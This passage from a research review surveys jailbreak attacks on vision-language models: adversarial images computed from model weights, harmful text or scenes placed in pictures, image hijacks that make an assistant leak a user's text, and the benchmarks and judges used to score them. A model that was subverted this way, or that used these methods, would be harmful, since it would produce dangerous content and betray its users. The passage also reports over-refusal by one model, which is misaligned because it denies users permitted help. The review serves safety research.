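Here $\hat{x}$ is a candidate image and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images the attacker allows. Each $y_i$ is one of $m$ harmful sentences, and $p(y_i \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability that the model writes that sentence when given the image. The penalty for each sentence, $-\log p$, is 0 when this probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The sum is the total penalty for all $m$ sentences, and "arg min" selects the image with the smallest total, $x_{\text{adv}}$.

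The formula contains no request. The attacker types a harmful instruction next to the image only after it is finished. Qi and colleagues wanted a universal attack, in which one image works with instructions that weren't used to compute it. Such an image could spread online, and people could use it without technical knowledge.

They tried two choices of $\mathcal{B}$. In the unconstrained version, the search began from random noise and the pixels could take any value. In the constrained version, it began from a photograph of a panda, $x_{\text{benign}}$, and no colour value could move further than a budget $\varepsilon$:

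$$\lVert \hat{x} - x_{\text{benign}} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The budgets were 16, 32 and 64 steps on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, which papers write as 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. A small budget keeps the picture looking like a panda. That matters when the attacker has to get the image past another person, but not when they are jailbreaking their own copy of a model.

### Why 66 sentences reached other subjects

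The set of harmful sentences consisted of only 66 insults: 21 against one gender, 28 against one racial group and 17 against humanity as a whole. Qi and colleagues got them by prompting the original LLaMA, which had no safety training, and choosing from its output by hand. The finished image still made MiniGPT-4 more likely to write disinformation and guides to violent crime, which the sentences did not cover.

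Their explanation draws on prompt tuning, a method for adapting a language model without changing its weights. A developer computes a set of input vectors that make the right answers more probable on a few examples of a new task. With those vectors in front of every input, the model often does the task about as well as a fine-tuned one, including on cases outside the examples. An adversarial image works the same way, because the connector turns it into input vectors. Qi and colleagues suggest that the 66 insults serve as examples of a "jailbroken mode", and that the model generalises from them as it would from examples of a useful task.

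The results fit the reasoning behind the method but do not show what happens inside the model. Wei and colleagues later found a direction in LLaVA-1.5's hidden states that leads from refusals to jailbreaks, which suggests a possible mechanism. An image that pushes the hidden state in that direction would weaken refusals on many subjects at once.

### Results on MiniGPT-4

The main test used 40 harmful instructions in four categories. For each instruction, Qi and colleagues sampled ten replies from the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4 and judged by hand whether each reply contained the harmful content. The table gives the share that did.

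| Input alongside the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial image, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial image, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial image, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Adversarial image, unconstrained | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
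| Adversarial text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The attack raised the rate in every category, though the rates for disinformation and violence were already about half without it. The effect was clearest for identity attacks, where the rate tripled. The replies also targeted groups not mentioned in the 66 sentences, including religious minorities and people with disabilities.

A larger pixel budget did not always strengthen the attack. For hostility to humanity, the rate fell from 73.3% at 32/255 to 53.3% at 64/255. This drop may mean little, because the percentages imply that the category had only three instructions, so each figure is based on 30 replies. The percentages for the other categories imply 13, 9 and 15 instructions.

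A larger automated test used the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,225 sentence openings from the web that tend to draw toxic continuations. The researchers scored MiniGPT-4's continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater, and counted those rated above 0.5 on at least one of six attributes. Their share rose from 34.8% with an ordinary image to 67.2% with the most effective adversarial one. Continuations that attacked identity groups, the main subject of the 66 sentences, rose from 2.7% to as much as 17.4%, while sexually explicit ones rose only from 12.2% to 16.9%. The image seems to make the model more harmful in general, and most of all on the subjects used to compute it.

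This benchmark measures offensive language, not compliance with dangerous requests, so Qi and colleagues also ran 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful behaviour from a language model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of the replies with an ordinary image and 20.7% to 24.7% with adversarial images. A second tool, which predicts how people would rate a reply, marked 36.3% as poor without the attack and up to 56.5% with it.

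The attack also worked on InstructBLIP and LLaVA when the researchers computed new images from each model's own weights. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic outputs rose from 34.2% to 61.3% for InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 52.3% for LLaVA. Images computed from one model's weights were less effective against other models in most cases. The attack succeeded on LLaVA even though its language model, LLaMA-2-Chat, had the strongest safety training of the three. Unlike the standard LLaVA recipe, Qi and colleagues kept that language model frozen to preserve its refusals, so the attack's success cannot be explained by visual fine-tuning weakening them.

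### Forcing chosen words

Shortly after Qi and colleagues published the first version of their paper, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, reported a narrower attack with a higher success rate. They took an ordinary conversation, chose a toxic phrase, and computed an image to make the model begin its next reply with that phrase, instead of looking for one image that works with many requests. They needed to target only the opening words because a model that starts with something harmful tends to continue the same way.

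The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA Adapter, a VLM that feeds image information into the inner layers of its language model. It started from an image of random noise and needed to change it only slightly. The average change, measured as the overall distance between the old and new pixel values, was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the MiniGPT-4 versions, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these averages give a factor of about 3 to 4.5.

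The 100% rate is not directly comparable to Qi and colleagues' 78.5%, because Carlini and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if it contained the chosen words, whatever came next. When they read some of the replies from a related test on text, they found a few that did not fit the label, including one in which the model swore at the user and then said it was joking. Their result shows that someone with the weights can very precisely control what a model writes, but Qi and colleagues' result is better evidence that one image can broadly disable refusals.

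### One method for several goals

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, extended this kind of control to behaviour that depends on what the user types. They tested LLaVA with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. Their objective, which they call Behaviour Matching, is

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x}{\arg\min} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\, T(c)\big)$$

where $c$ is a text that a user might type and $C$ is a large collection of such texts. $M(x,c)$ stands for the model's output probabilities when it receives image $x$ and text $c$, and $T(c)$ is the output that the attacker wants in that case. The penalty $\mathcal{L}$ is the same kind of negative log probability that Qi and colleagues used. The difference is that their formula has a fixed list of sentences and no user text, while this one can specify a different output for every text.

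The change allows attacks in which the user is the victim. Bailey and colleagues considered an assistant that can read web pages and send email, and that encounters an image someone has planted. One of their images made LLaVA answer with a fixed message containing a link, whatever the user had asked, and worked on all 1,000 test instructions at a budget of 32/255. Another made the model write a command to email the user's text to the attacker, with 96% success at the same budget. The attacker doesn't need to control the whole image. For the fixed message, a square patch covering 7% of the image was enough for 95% success if it stayed in one place, but a patch that could appear anywhere had to cover about half the image.

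Some behaviours are easy to describe in an instruction, but the wanted answers are hard to write out. For these, Bailey and colleagues recorded the probabilities the model produced when given the written instruction, then computed an image that led to the same probabilities without it. They demonstrated this with an instruction to believe that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. On 20 test questions, the best image produced answers consistent with the move 85% of the time, against 100% for the written instruction. The model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower. The attack needed large changes to the picture, and success fell to 40% when changes were limited to 32/255 and to 5% at 8/255.

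They designed their jailbreak image to make the model begin its replies to harmful requests by agreeing. On 100 new requests, with success judged by hand, the success rate rose from 4% with an ordinary photograph to 92% when each pixel could change by at most 8/255 or 16/255 of its range. With no limit on the pixels, it was only 64%.

An attacker with no limit on how much the image may change can still use any image allowed under a small limit, so a perfect search would never do worse on its objective when the limit is loosened. The attack's success rate can still fall, because the objective is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. Bailey and colleagues think their unconstrained images fitted the proxy too closely, so the model repeated the agreeable opening and then failed to answer the question. The same may be true of Qi and colleagues' attack on InstructBLIP, where the tightest limit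 gave the highest toxicity (61.3%) and the unconstrained image the lowest (55.7%), although those figures varied by several points between runs.

### Images compared with text

All three teams compared their images with computed text, and the images usually worked better. This is partly because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter or darker, and so can follow the gradient in small steps. To change text, the attacker has to swap one word for another and check the result.

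To make the comparison as even as possible, Qi and colleagues replaced the 32 vectors that MiniGPT-4 receives for an image with 32 text tokens, and searched for the tokens that best met the same objective. The search took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and still did not reduce the penalty as far as the most tightly constrained image did. The text raised the share of toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts to 54.8%, compared with 67.2% for the most effective image. On the 40 instructions, it was less effective than the unconstrained image in every category.

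On violence and crime, the text attack scored 24.0%, below the 50.1% that MiniGPT-4 reached with an ordinary image and no attack. One likely reason is that the text replaced the image. If including any image makes this model less likely to refuse, the text attack had more refusals to overcome, and comparing the two scores understates its effect.

Carlini and colleagues questioned whether the text attacks of the time could measure a model's safety. They let two existing methods change up to 30 tokens, and neither made Vicuna write the chosen toxic phrase more than 8% of the time. The better one reached 61% on plain LLaMA and 84% on the older GPT-2, which suggested that Vicuna's safety training was working. To test the attacks themselves, the team built puzzles for GPT-2, each with at least one solution they had already found by trying huge numbers of token sequences. The better method solved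 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because it failed on most puzzles known to be solvable, its failure against a model does not show that the model is safe. Image attacks had already shown that some input vectors lead to harmful output, so the team conjectured that a better text attack would find words that do so too.

This soon proved right for jailbreaks. Bailey and colleagues tested a newer text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on the LLaMA-2-Chat version of LLaVA. It succeeded on 82% of harmful requests, less than their best image (92%) but more than their unconstrained image (64%). Images still did much better when the output had to be exact. The text attack produced the fixed message 13.5% of the time and never made the model leak the user's text.

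Even this comparison probably understates how well text attacks work. Bailey and colleagues allowed 32 adversarial tokens, which they describe as the number that LLaVA uses for one image. However, LLaVA has no Q-Former to condense the image and passes on a vector for every patch, or 256 for an image of this size. The image attack therefore controlled eight times as much of the input. Qi and colleagues noted that no theory guarantees the advantage of images and that better text methods might narrow it. The evidence supports only the conclusion that, for an attacker with the weights, images are easier to use and give finer control, and that computed text can also defeat safety training on text.

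### Stricter judging

Qi and colleagues released their code, and later researchers have rerun the attack under other conditions. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested five white-box attacks on the same Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4. It counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful, fulfilled the request and gave a reasonable amount of detail. Under this rule, Qi and colleagues' attack succeeded 47.9% of the time. The most successful attack, which adjusts the image and the text together, reached 62.9%, and the other three scored between 15.4% and 37.1%.

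The requests were different too, so the judging alone doesn't explain the gap between 47.9% and the earlier figures. Still, most replies lacked detail. Jia and colleagues scored detail from 1 to 5, and the average for four of the five attacks was below 2.6. They point out that the model may have withheld detail or been unable to provide more. Carlini and colleagues made a similar observation in 2023, when an attacked model gave what they called "rather poor advice" on committing a crime, probably because it was not capable of better. A high success rate on these models shows that their refusals fail, but not how much the answers would help a criminal. The same failure would matter more in a more capable model.

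White-box attacks have continued to improve on other models. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 93% on certain models with a single image that makes the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase.

### Similar results without gradients

Attackers without access to a model's gradients can still carry out these attacks, but more slowly. In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) used Qi and colleagues' objective on all three 2023 models, but estimated the gradients by altering the image at random and measuring how the model's output changed. They tested the images on 100 harmful requests and judged the results by hand. The attack succeeded 83% of the time on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4.

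They also used Qi and colleagues' 40 instructions. With unconstrained images on MiniGPT-4, the two attacks came out within about four percentage points of each other in every category. The comparison is less exact than it looks, because GPT-4o judged the new replies and people had judged the old ones. The estimated gradients made the attack much slower and reduced the memory it needed:

| Model | Time with gradients | Time without | Memory with gradients | Memory without |
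|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9 hours | 55 hours | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaVA | 6 hours | 48 hours | 62 GB | 30 GB |
| InstructBLIP | 3 hours | 22 hours | 38 GB | 29 GB |

Guan and colleagues call the attack black-box, but its objective uses the probability that the model gives to each of the chosen harmful sentences, which a service that returns only text does not reveal. Their results show that an attacker doesn't need gradients, but not that the attack would work through a chat window.

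*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports that a model's text replies alone can guide an attack, with success rates competitive with those of attacks that use the model's probabilities. Its image experiments made models misidentify what a picture showed rather than jailbreaking them.

### The FIU study

*JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025), a white-box, gradient-based attack from Florida International University (FIU), received wider attention in 2026. It replaces the fixed pixel budget with a penalty that grows as the image departs from the original, and again uses 66 derogatory sentences as targets. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic outputs rose from 28.0% to 66.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 33.7% to 69.2% for a model the paper calls BLIP-2. The best fixed-budget images reached 57.1% and 64.0% in the same tests.

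The second model is almost certainly InstructBLIP. The paper's full name for it is "BLIP-2 Vicuna-13B (Instruct)", and its toxicity without an attack is within a percentage point of what Qi and colleagues measured for InstructBLIP. The result therefore adds to the evidence on the 2023 models but does not cover a new model.

Mia and Amini's own measurements cast doubt on their claim that their changes to the image are imperceptible. Their image had a structural similarity of 0.474 to the original, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.598 for the attack with a budget of 16/255. Their image also scored as more altered on a second measure, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person.

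They then computed new images from 130 target replies about transport and asked 150 questions on that subject, with GPT-5 as the judge. The share of harmful replies rose from 30.0% to 75.3% for the model they call BLIP-2 and from 46.7% to 84.7% for MiniGPT-4. This suggests that an attacker can adapt the method to a chosen subject by changing the target sentences.

The university's announcement, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), says the images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses, although the paper's figures show increases of 1.8 to 2.5 times. It also presents the finding as a risk to small businesses that use AI for accounting or customer service. The experiments tested only two research models from 2023, so the risk to businesses depends on how many use open-weight models with similarly weak protection. The announcement also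 mentions detailed instructions for getting past a traffic light without a ticket. The example printed in the paper is about rolling through stop signs unnoticed by cameras, and the model's advice includes coming to a complete stop.

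## Harmful text and scenes in images, and the tests built from them

An attacker can also jailbreak a VLM with a picture that a person can easily understand. The picture shows the harmful part of the request as written words, an object or a scene, and the typed message refers to it in neutral terms. A model whose safety training covered only typed text may then answer a request that it would refuse if it were all typed.

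Making such a picture takes an image editor or an image generator. These are black-box attacks, so anyone who can upload a picture to a chatbot can try one, and withholding a model's weights does not prevent them.

### Writing the request into the picture

Gong and colleagues designed FigStep for an attacker who can send only one message. It puts the harmful instruction in an image as text. GPT-4 wrote 500 questions on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid, and the researchers tested each question first as typed text without an image and then with FigStep. They read all 66,000 of the study's replies themselves and counted a question as a success if any of its five replies broke the policies.

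| Model | Success with typed question | Success with FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

Other papers usually quote the 82.5% average, but the effect of the attack is the difference between the two columns, which varies widely between models. MiniGPT-4 with the larger Vicuna already answered most of the questions when they were typed as text, so FigStep added less than two percentage points. CogVLM shows the largest gain. Without a picture, it tended to reply that the image contained no information, and the researchers counted those replies as harmless, so its low starting score doesn't show that it was good at refusing.

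MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat is the most informative case because that language model does refuse harmful requests. On the seven topics where its safety training was strongest, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 76.9%.

To test how much the picture contributed, Gong and colleagues took 50 of the questions and gave the models all of FigStep's words as typed text, including those normally in the image. The 13B LLaVA-1.5 answered 60% of the questions in this form and 92% with the picture. MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat answered 30% and 90%. The wording alone had some effect, since LLaVA-1.5 had answered only 32% of the plain questions. Moving the words into an image made a bigger difference for MiniGPT-4 than for LLaVA-1.5.

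An image of the original question, with a typed request to answer it, succeeded on none of the questions with LLaVA-1.5 and on 26% with MiniGPT-4. The attack's success therefore depends on how the request is phrased as well as on whether it appears in the image.

### Using one model to attack another

FigStep presents every request in the same format. *IDEATOR*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, automates the search for a picture and a message that work together. One VLM is given a harmful goal and writes a message and a description of a picture. An image generator draws the picture, and the program sends it with the message to the target model. The attacking model then receives the target's reply and revises its attempt.

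In the main experiment, the researchers used MiniGPT-4 with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as the attacking model, partly because Vicuna writes jailbreaks more readily than LLaMA. An open-weight model with weak refusals can thus be used to attack other models, including ones whose weights are secret.

They tested 100 goals from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and checked by hand that each reply they counted was relevant and actionable. Against another copy of MiniGPT-4, the attack succeeded on 94% of the goals, using an average of 5.34 queries per success. Qi and colleagues' adversarial image reached 68% in the same test, and a white-box attack that computes both image and text also reached 94%.

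The comparison favours IDEATOR, though, because it could make up to 21 attempts at each goal, with feedback from the target between rounds. With a single attempt it succeeded on 45% of goals, a lower rate than Qi and colleagues' image achieved and only ten points above the 35% that MiniGPT-4 answered with no attack. Most of the 94% success rate comes from repeated attempts, so a strict baseline would also send the plain request 21 times.

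The picture also contributed less than the method's description suggests. The adversarial messages succeeded on 86% of the goals without pictures, and the pictures succeeded on 85% without those messages, so combining them added about eight points.

Wang, Li and colleagues then tested the pairs made against MiniGPT-4 on three other models. The attack success rate was 82% on LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon, a Meta model that, unlike the others, processes image and text together from the start. The baselines on these models were only 7%, 12% and 16%, so the attack accounts for most of the harmful answers, and these figures are better evidence of its strength than the 94%.

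### From attacks to benchmarks

Each of these attacks produces an image and text that anyone can send to any VLM, so researchers can save a large set of these pairs and use it as a standard test. Three such benchmarks appear often in work on the 2023 models, and they differ in what they hold constant.

MM-SafetyBench tests each question with different types of picture. It has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, according to *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026). Weng and colleagues describe the three types: an image of the harmful subject generated by Stable Diffusion, the key phrase written as text, and the two combined. The combination is the most effective attack. The typed message is a question about whatever the picture shows.

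The original MM-SafetyBench study tested 12 models and reported their attack success and refusal rates. Later papers often reuse the questions but score the answers differently. For example, *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* has GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 or 5 as a success. Two papers can therefore report different MM-SafetyBench results for the same model, and both can be correct.

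Wang, Li and colleagues used IDEATOR to make VLJailbreakBench, a set of finished attacks based on 916 harmful requests on 12 topics. For the base set, they had MiniGPT-4 attack LLaVA-1.5 and kept one successful image-text pair per request. For a harder challenge set, they used Google's Gemini models, with the safety settings turned off, to attack GPT-4o mini, and kept three pairs per request. The reported total is 3,654 samples.

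They tested 11 models on the challenge set in early 2025, using Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to judge whether each attack had succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19.7%) and most often against GPT-4o mini (72.2%). The success rate was 71.4% for both the open-weight Qwen2-VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking itself, and lower, at 55.3%, for MiniGPT-v2, a 2023 model.

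GPT-4o mini's last place is weak evidence of how safe it is, because the challenge set contains only attacks that had already worked on it. More surprisingly, over a quarter of those attacks failed when repeated. The model's replies may vary between runs, or the judge may have been stricter than the method used to select the samples. The judge is also an awkward choice because the same Gemini model helped write the attacks and was itself tested.

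MMJ-Bench, by Weng and colleagues, compares attacks and defences rather than supplying a set of pictures. It applies six attacks to the same 200 requests on six open-weight models, then repeats the tests with four defences. Three of the attacks (FigStep, MM-SafetyBench's method and HADES) put harmful content in the picture, and the other three compute an adversarial image. The benchmark also includes MM-Vet, a test of ordinary visual tasks, to check whether a defence improves safety at the expense of the model's usefulness.

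If a test uses a fixed format, a simple defence can learn to recognise it and score well without making the model any safer against other pictures.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Reported success rates for FigStep on MiniGPT-4 vary widely. Gong and colleagues reported 85.2% for the version with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Weng and colleagues reported 22% on a 13B MiniGPT-4 with GPT-4 as the judge, and 11.5% with the HarmBench classifier. The two teams used different questions, and Gong and colleagues gave the model five attempts at each.

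Repeated attempts can account for a lot. If a model answers a harmful question with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model complies one time in ten, the chance that it complies at least once in five independent attempts is 41%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the increase is usually smaller, but repeated attempts raise the baseline's success rate as well as the attack's.

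Weng and colleagues measured FigStep's success rate with two judges, changing nothing else. Averaged over their six models, the rate was 51.7% with GPT-4 as the judge and 25.1% with the classifier. The gap was widest for Qwen-VL (85.5% against 42%) and nearly as wide for InstructBLIP (54% against 14%), which often just repeated the text in the picture. The researchers think GPT-4 counts any harmful description as a success, while the classifier may not count a reply that doesn't answer the request.

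The disagreement was much smaller for adversarial images, which come with a plainly typed request, so the two judges rank the attacks differently. HADES ranked first under GPT-4, with an average of 54.1%, while an adversarial image ranked first under the classifier, with 42.1%. Whether harmful pictures work better than adversarial images therefore depends on which judge a reader trusts. The classifier's rule is more relevant for someone worried about usable instructions.

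A low score can also mean that the model failed to understand the task. When Weng and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 FigStep pictures, it tended to apologise for being unable to generate images. Many of its failures to comply were therefore not refusals, and a version that read pictures better might be less safe.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* avoids this problem by counting misunderstandings separately. In one of its attacks that replace an object in a scene, Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with 3.2% of requests and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with 29.2%. Claude refused 83.0%, while Qwen3-VL refused only 1.6% and misunderstood 64.2%. Judged by success rate alone, Qwen3-VL would seem to resist this attack about 70% of the time, even though it rarely refuses.

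Recent automated judges agree fairly well with people when the scoring rules are clear. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people and GPT-4o mini apply the same rules to 50 replies from InternVL3.5-8B, an open-weight model from 2025. By majority vote, the people rated 80% of the attacks successful, while GPT-4o mini rated 72% successful. The three people's individual figures ranged from 76% to 82%. An eight-point error matters when two models have similar scores, but choosing a different scoring rule changes the scores much more.

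### Scores in 2026

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the new benchmarks, separates influences that earlier tests had mixed together. It combines 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of accompanying picture and two ways of delivering the instruction (typed or written in an image), for a total of 16,320 test cases. The researchers ran every case on each of 16 models. GPT-5 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

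| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% |

GPT-5 judged its own replies here, which could bias the result in its favor. But its rate was also low in Jia and colleagues' benchmark, at 4.2% for FigStep.

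Writing the instruction in an image no longer made attacks more successful on average. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and instructions in images 40.6%. Models sometimes misread the images, but excluding those cases only narrowed the gap, to 50.9% against 42.3%. FigStep had nearly doubled the average success rate on the 2023 models. The tests differ in wording and scoring, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure progress, but the change fits the evidence that developers have since trained their models to refuse harmful text in images.

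The size of this effect varied by model. Success rates for typed and pictured instructions differed by 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a recent open model in the LLaVA line, and by less than one point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The content of the picture still mattered. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time without a picture, 37.0% with a blank one and 47.7% with a picture of an official-looking authorisation. The blank image had only a small effect, in sharp contrast to its effect on LLaVA-1.5, though the average could hide opposite changes in individual models. Wording had the largest effect, with a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the most and least successful phrasings.

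Wu and colleagues provide the most recent side-by-side results, from November 2026. They used Jia and colleagues' rule, under which a reply counts only if it is harmful, fits the request and gives enough detail. Three of the four tests below use questions from seven MM-SafetyBench categories. The fourth is their own SceneSafetyBench, which has 375 image-question pairs. Each image shows a situation connected with a harmful activity, and the question asks about the situation without stating the harmful aim.

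| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture related to the request | 4.4% | 23.4% | 9.7% | 23.7% | 10.8% |
| FigStep | 27.9% | 38.2% | 21.3% | 37.7% | 33.3% |
| Request in encoded form | 67.0% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| SceneSafetyBench | 45.6% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 66.7% | 45.6% |

Attacks that use pictures in the older MM-SafetyBench style now fail most of the time. Those that use depicted scenes succeed far more often, on both closed and open models. Wu and colleagues built an automated attack from such scenes, with an average success rate of 71.2% over eight models and 87.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B. The Qwen3-VL-8B figure may be somewhat high because the attack program used that model to check its pictures before sending them. However, Qwen3-VL-8B does not have the weak baseline that complicates the MiniGPT-4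 results. On four of the seven categories, it answered 6.8% of the requests as plain text and 94.8% under attack.

No model in the table is the safest on every test, and a ranking from one kind of attack is a poor guide to the ranking on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied with the encoded requests and Gemini 3.5 Flash complied with nearly all of them, but the two were only about four points apart on FigStep.

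*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use, with 1,181 image-request pairs, including some that are sensitive but harmless. It measured the unsafe compliance rate, which is the share of unsafe requests that a model answered when it should have warned or refused. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 20.7%, followed by three open-weight Qwen3-VL models at 32.0% (4B), 34.0% (8B) and 38.7% (235B). The closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54.0%, and InternVL3-8B reached 62.9%.

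Claude's low rate came with over-refusal. The judge marked 29.6% of its results as too restrictive for the situation. The 4B Qwen3-VL had the highest accuracy across safe and unsafe requests together, at 52.8%, against 41.5% for Claude. Success rates based only on harmful requests don't measure over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

### Whether open models do worse for their age and size

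Open-weight models do look worse on raw averages. Wang, Wang and colleagues found a mean success rate of 51.6% for eight open models and 38.5% for eight models they call "proprietary-access". The second group seems to include two models with public weights, GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.5, which the team probably reached through an online service. Counting those two as open widens the gap to 52.7% against 32.3%. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 account for most of that gap, and the other four closed models average 45.7%.

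A model's age clearly affects its score. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.8% on this benchmark, while its predecessor of similar size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 59.5%. Li and Liu found a smaller improvement, from 55.9% to 34.0%. Comparing a 2023 open model with a 2026 closed one therefore reflects three years of safety training as well as any effect of openness.

Larger models haven't generally been safer than smaller ones in the same family. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, used an attack that spreads a request across text in several images. It succeeded on 48.1% of requests with the 4B Qwen3-VL, 52.7% with the 8B and 57.6% with the 30B. Li and Liu's rates for the Qwen3-VL family also rise slightly with size, while those for InternVL3 fall slightly, from 62.9% at 8B to 60.2% at 14B. Larger models may follow complicated pictures more reliably,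 giving the attack more chances to work. Li and Liu caution that the models differ in more than size.

The closed models in Chen and colleagues' test were no safer than the open ones as a group. GPT-4o mini reached 59.3%, GPT-4.1 mini 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 44.0%.

These data can't show whether open models are less safe than closed models of the same age and size. Most of the open models tested have 4 to 14 billion parameters, but developers generally don't publish the sizes of the closed ones. A closed service may also screen requests before or after the model handles them. Wu and colleagues count a request that a provider blocks as a failed attack, so their scores for closed models can reflect the effect of a filter that the downloaded models lacked.

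Qwen3-VL comes nearest to a controlled comparison of open and closed models, because Alibaba offers both downloadable versions and a closed one, Qwen3-VL-Plus. In *MMJailBench* the closed version did much worse than the open 8B model, at 62.0% against 19.8%. Jia and colleagues compared it with the open 30B model and found that which was more vulnerable depended on the attack. FigStep succeeded on 30.9% of requests with the open model and 13.9% with the closed one, but an attack using encoded requests succeeded on 34.6% with the open model and 52.2% with the closed one.

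## Whether an image made on one model works on another

An attacker without a closed model's weights can compute an adversarial image on an open-weight model and try it on the closed one. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. How much a published attack on MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA threatens commercial products therefore depends largely on transfer. The danger is mostly to products that run open models unless the images transfer well, in which case publishing the attack also means publishing one on closed models.

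In 2023 there were two reasons to expect that an image made to attack one vision-language model would work on others. Adversarial images that fool one image classifier often fool others. Zou and colleagues had also used open-weight language models to compute strings of text that jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

### Transfer between the 2023 models

Qi and colleagues computed images on each of three models, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, and also tested them on the other two. The table gives the share of toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts, the set of sentence openings they used for their automated tests.

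| Image computed on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

The table shows only the strongest of four images for each pair of models, and all of those raised the rate. In the full results, 7 of the 24 transfer tests gave a lower rate than with no attack. The four images made on LLaVA averaged 34.2% on MiniGPT-4, no higher than with an ordinary picture.

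Transfer from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP was much more reliable, and all four images raised the rate by at least 16 points. Both models use a Q-Former, and they have the same type of encoder and the same size of Vicuna. The LLaVA in this test shares none of these parts.

Qi and colleagues did not report transfer results for their 40 harmful instructions, so their results do not show whether an image made on one model gets another to answer harmful requests. The toxicity that transferred was mostly mild. On MiniGPT-4, images from the other two models raised the share of outputs with profanity from 25.1% to as much as 39.0%. The share attacking identity groups rose only from 2.7% to at most 3.7%, compared with 17.4% for an image made on MiniGPT-4 itself. On LLaVA, almost none of the outputs counted as severely toxic.

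### A test on more than 40 models

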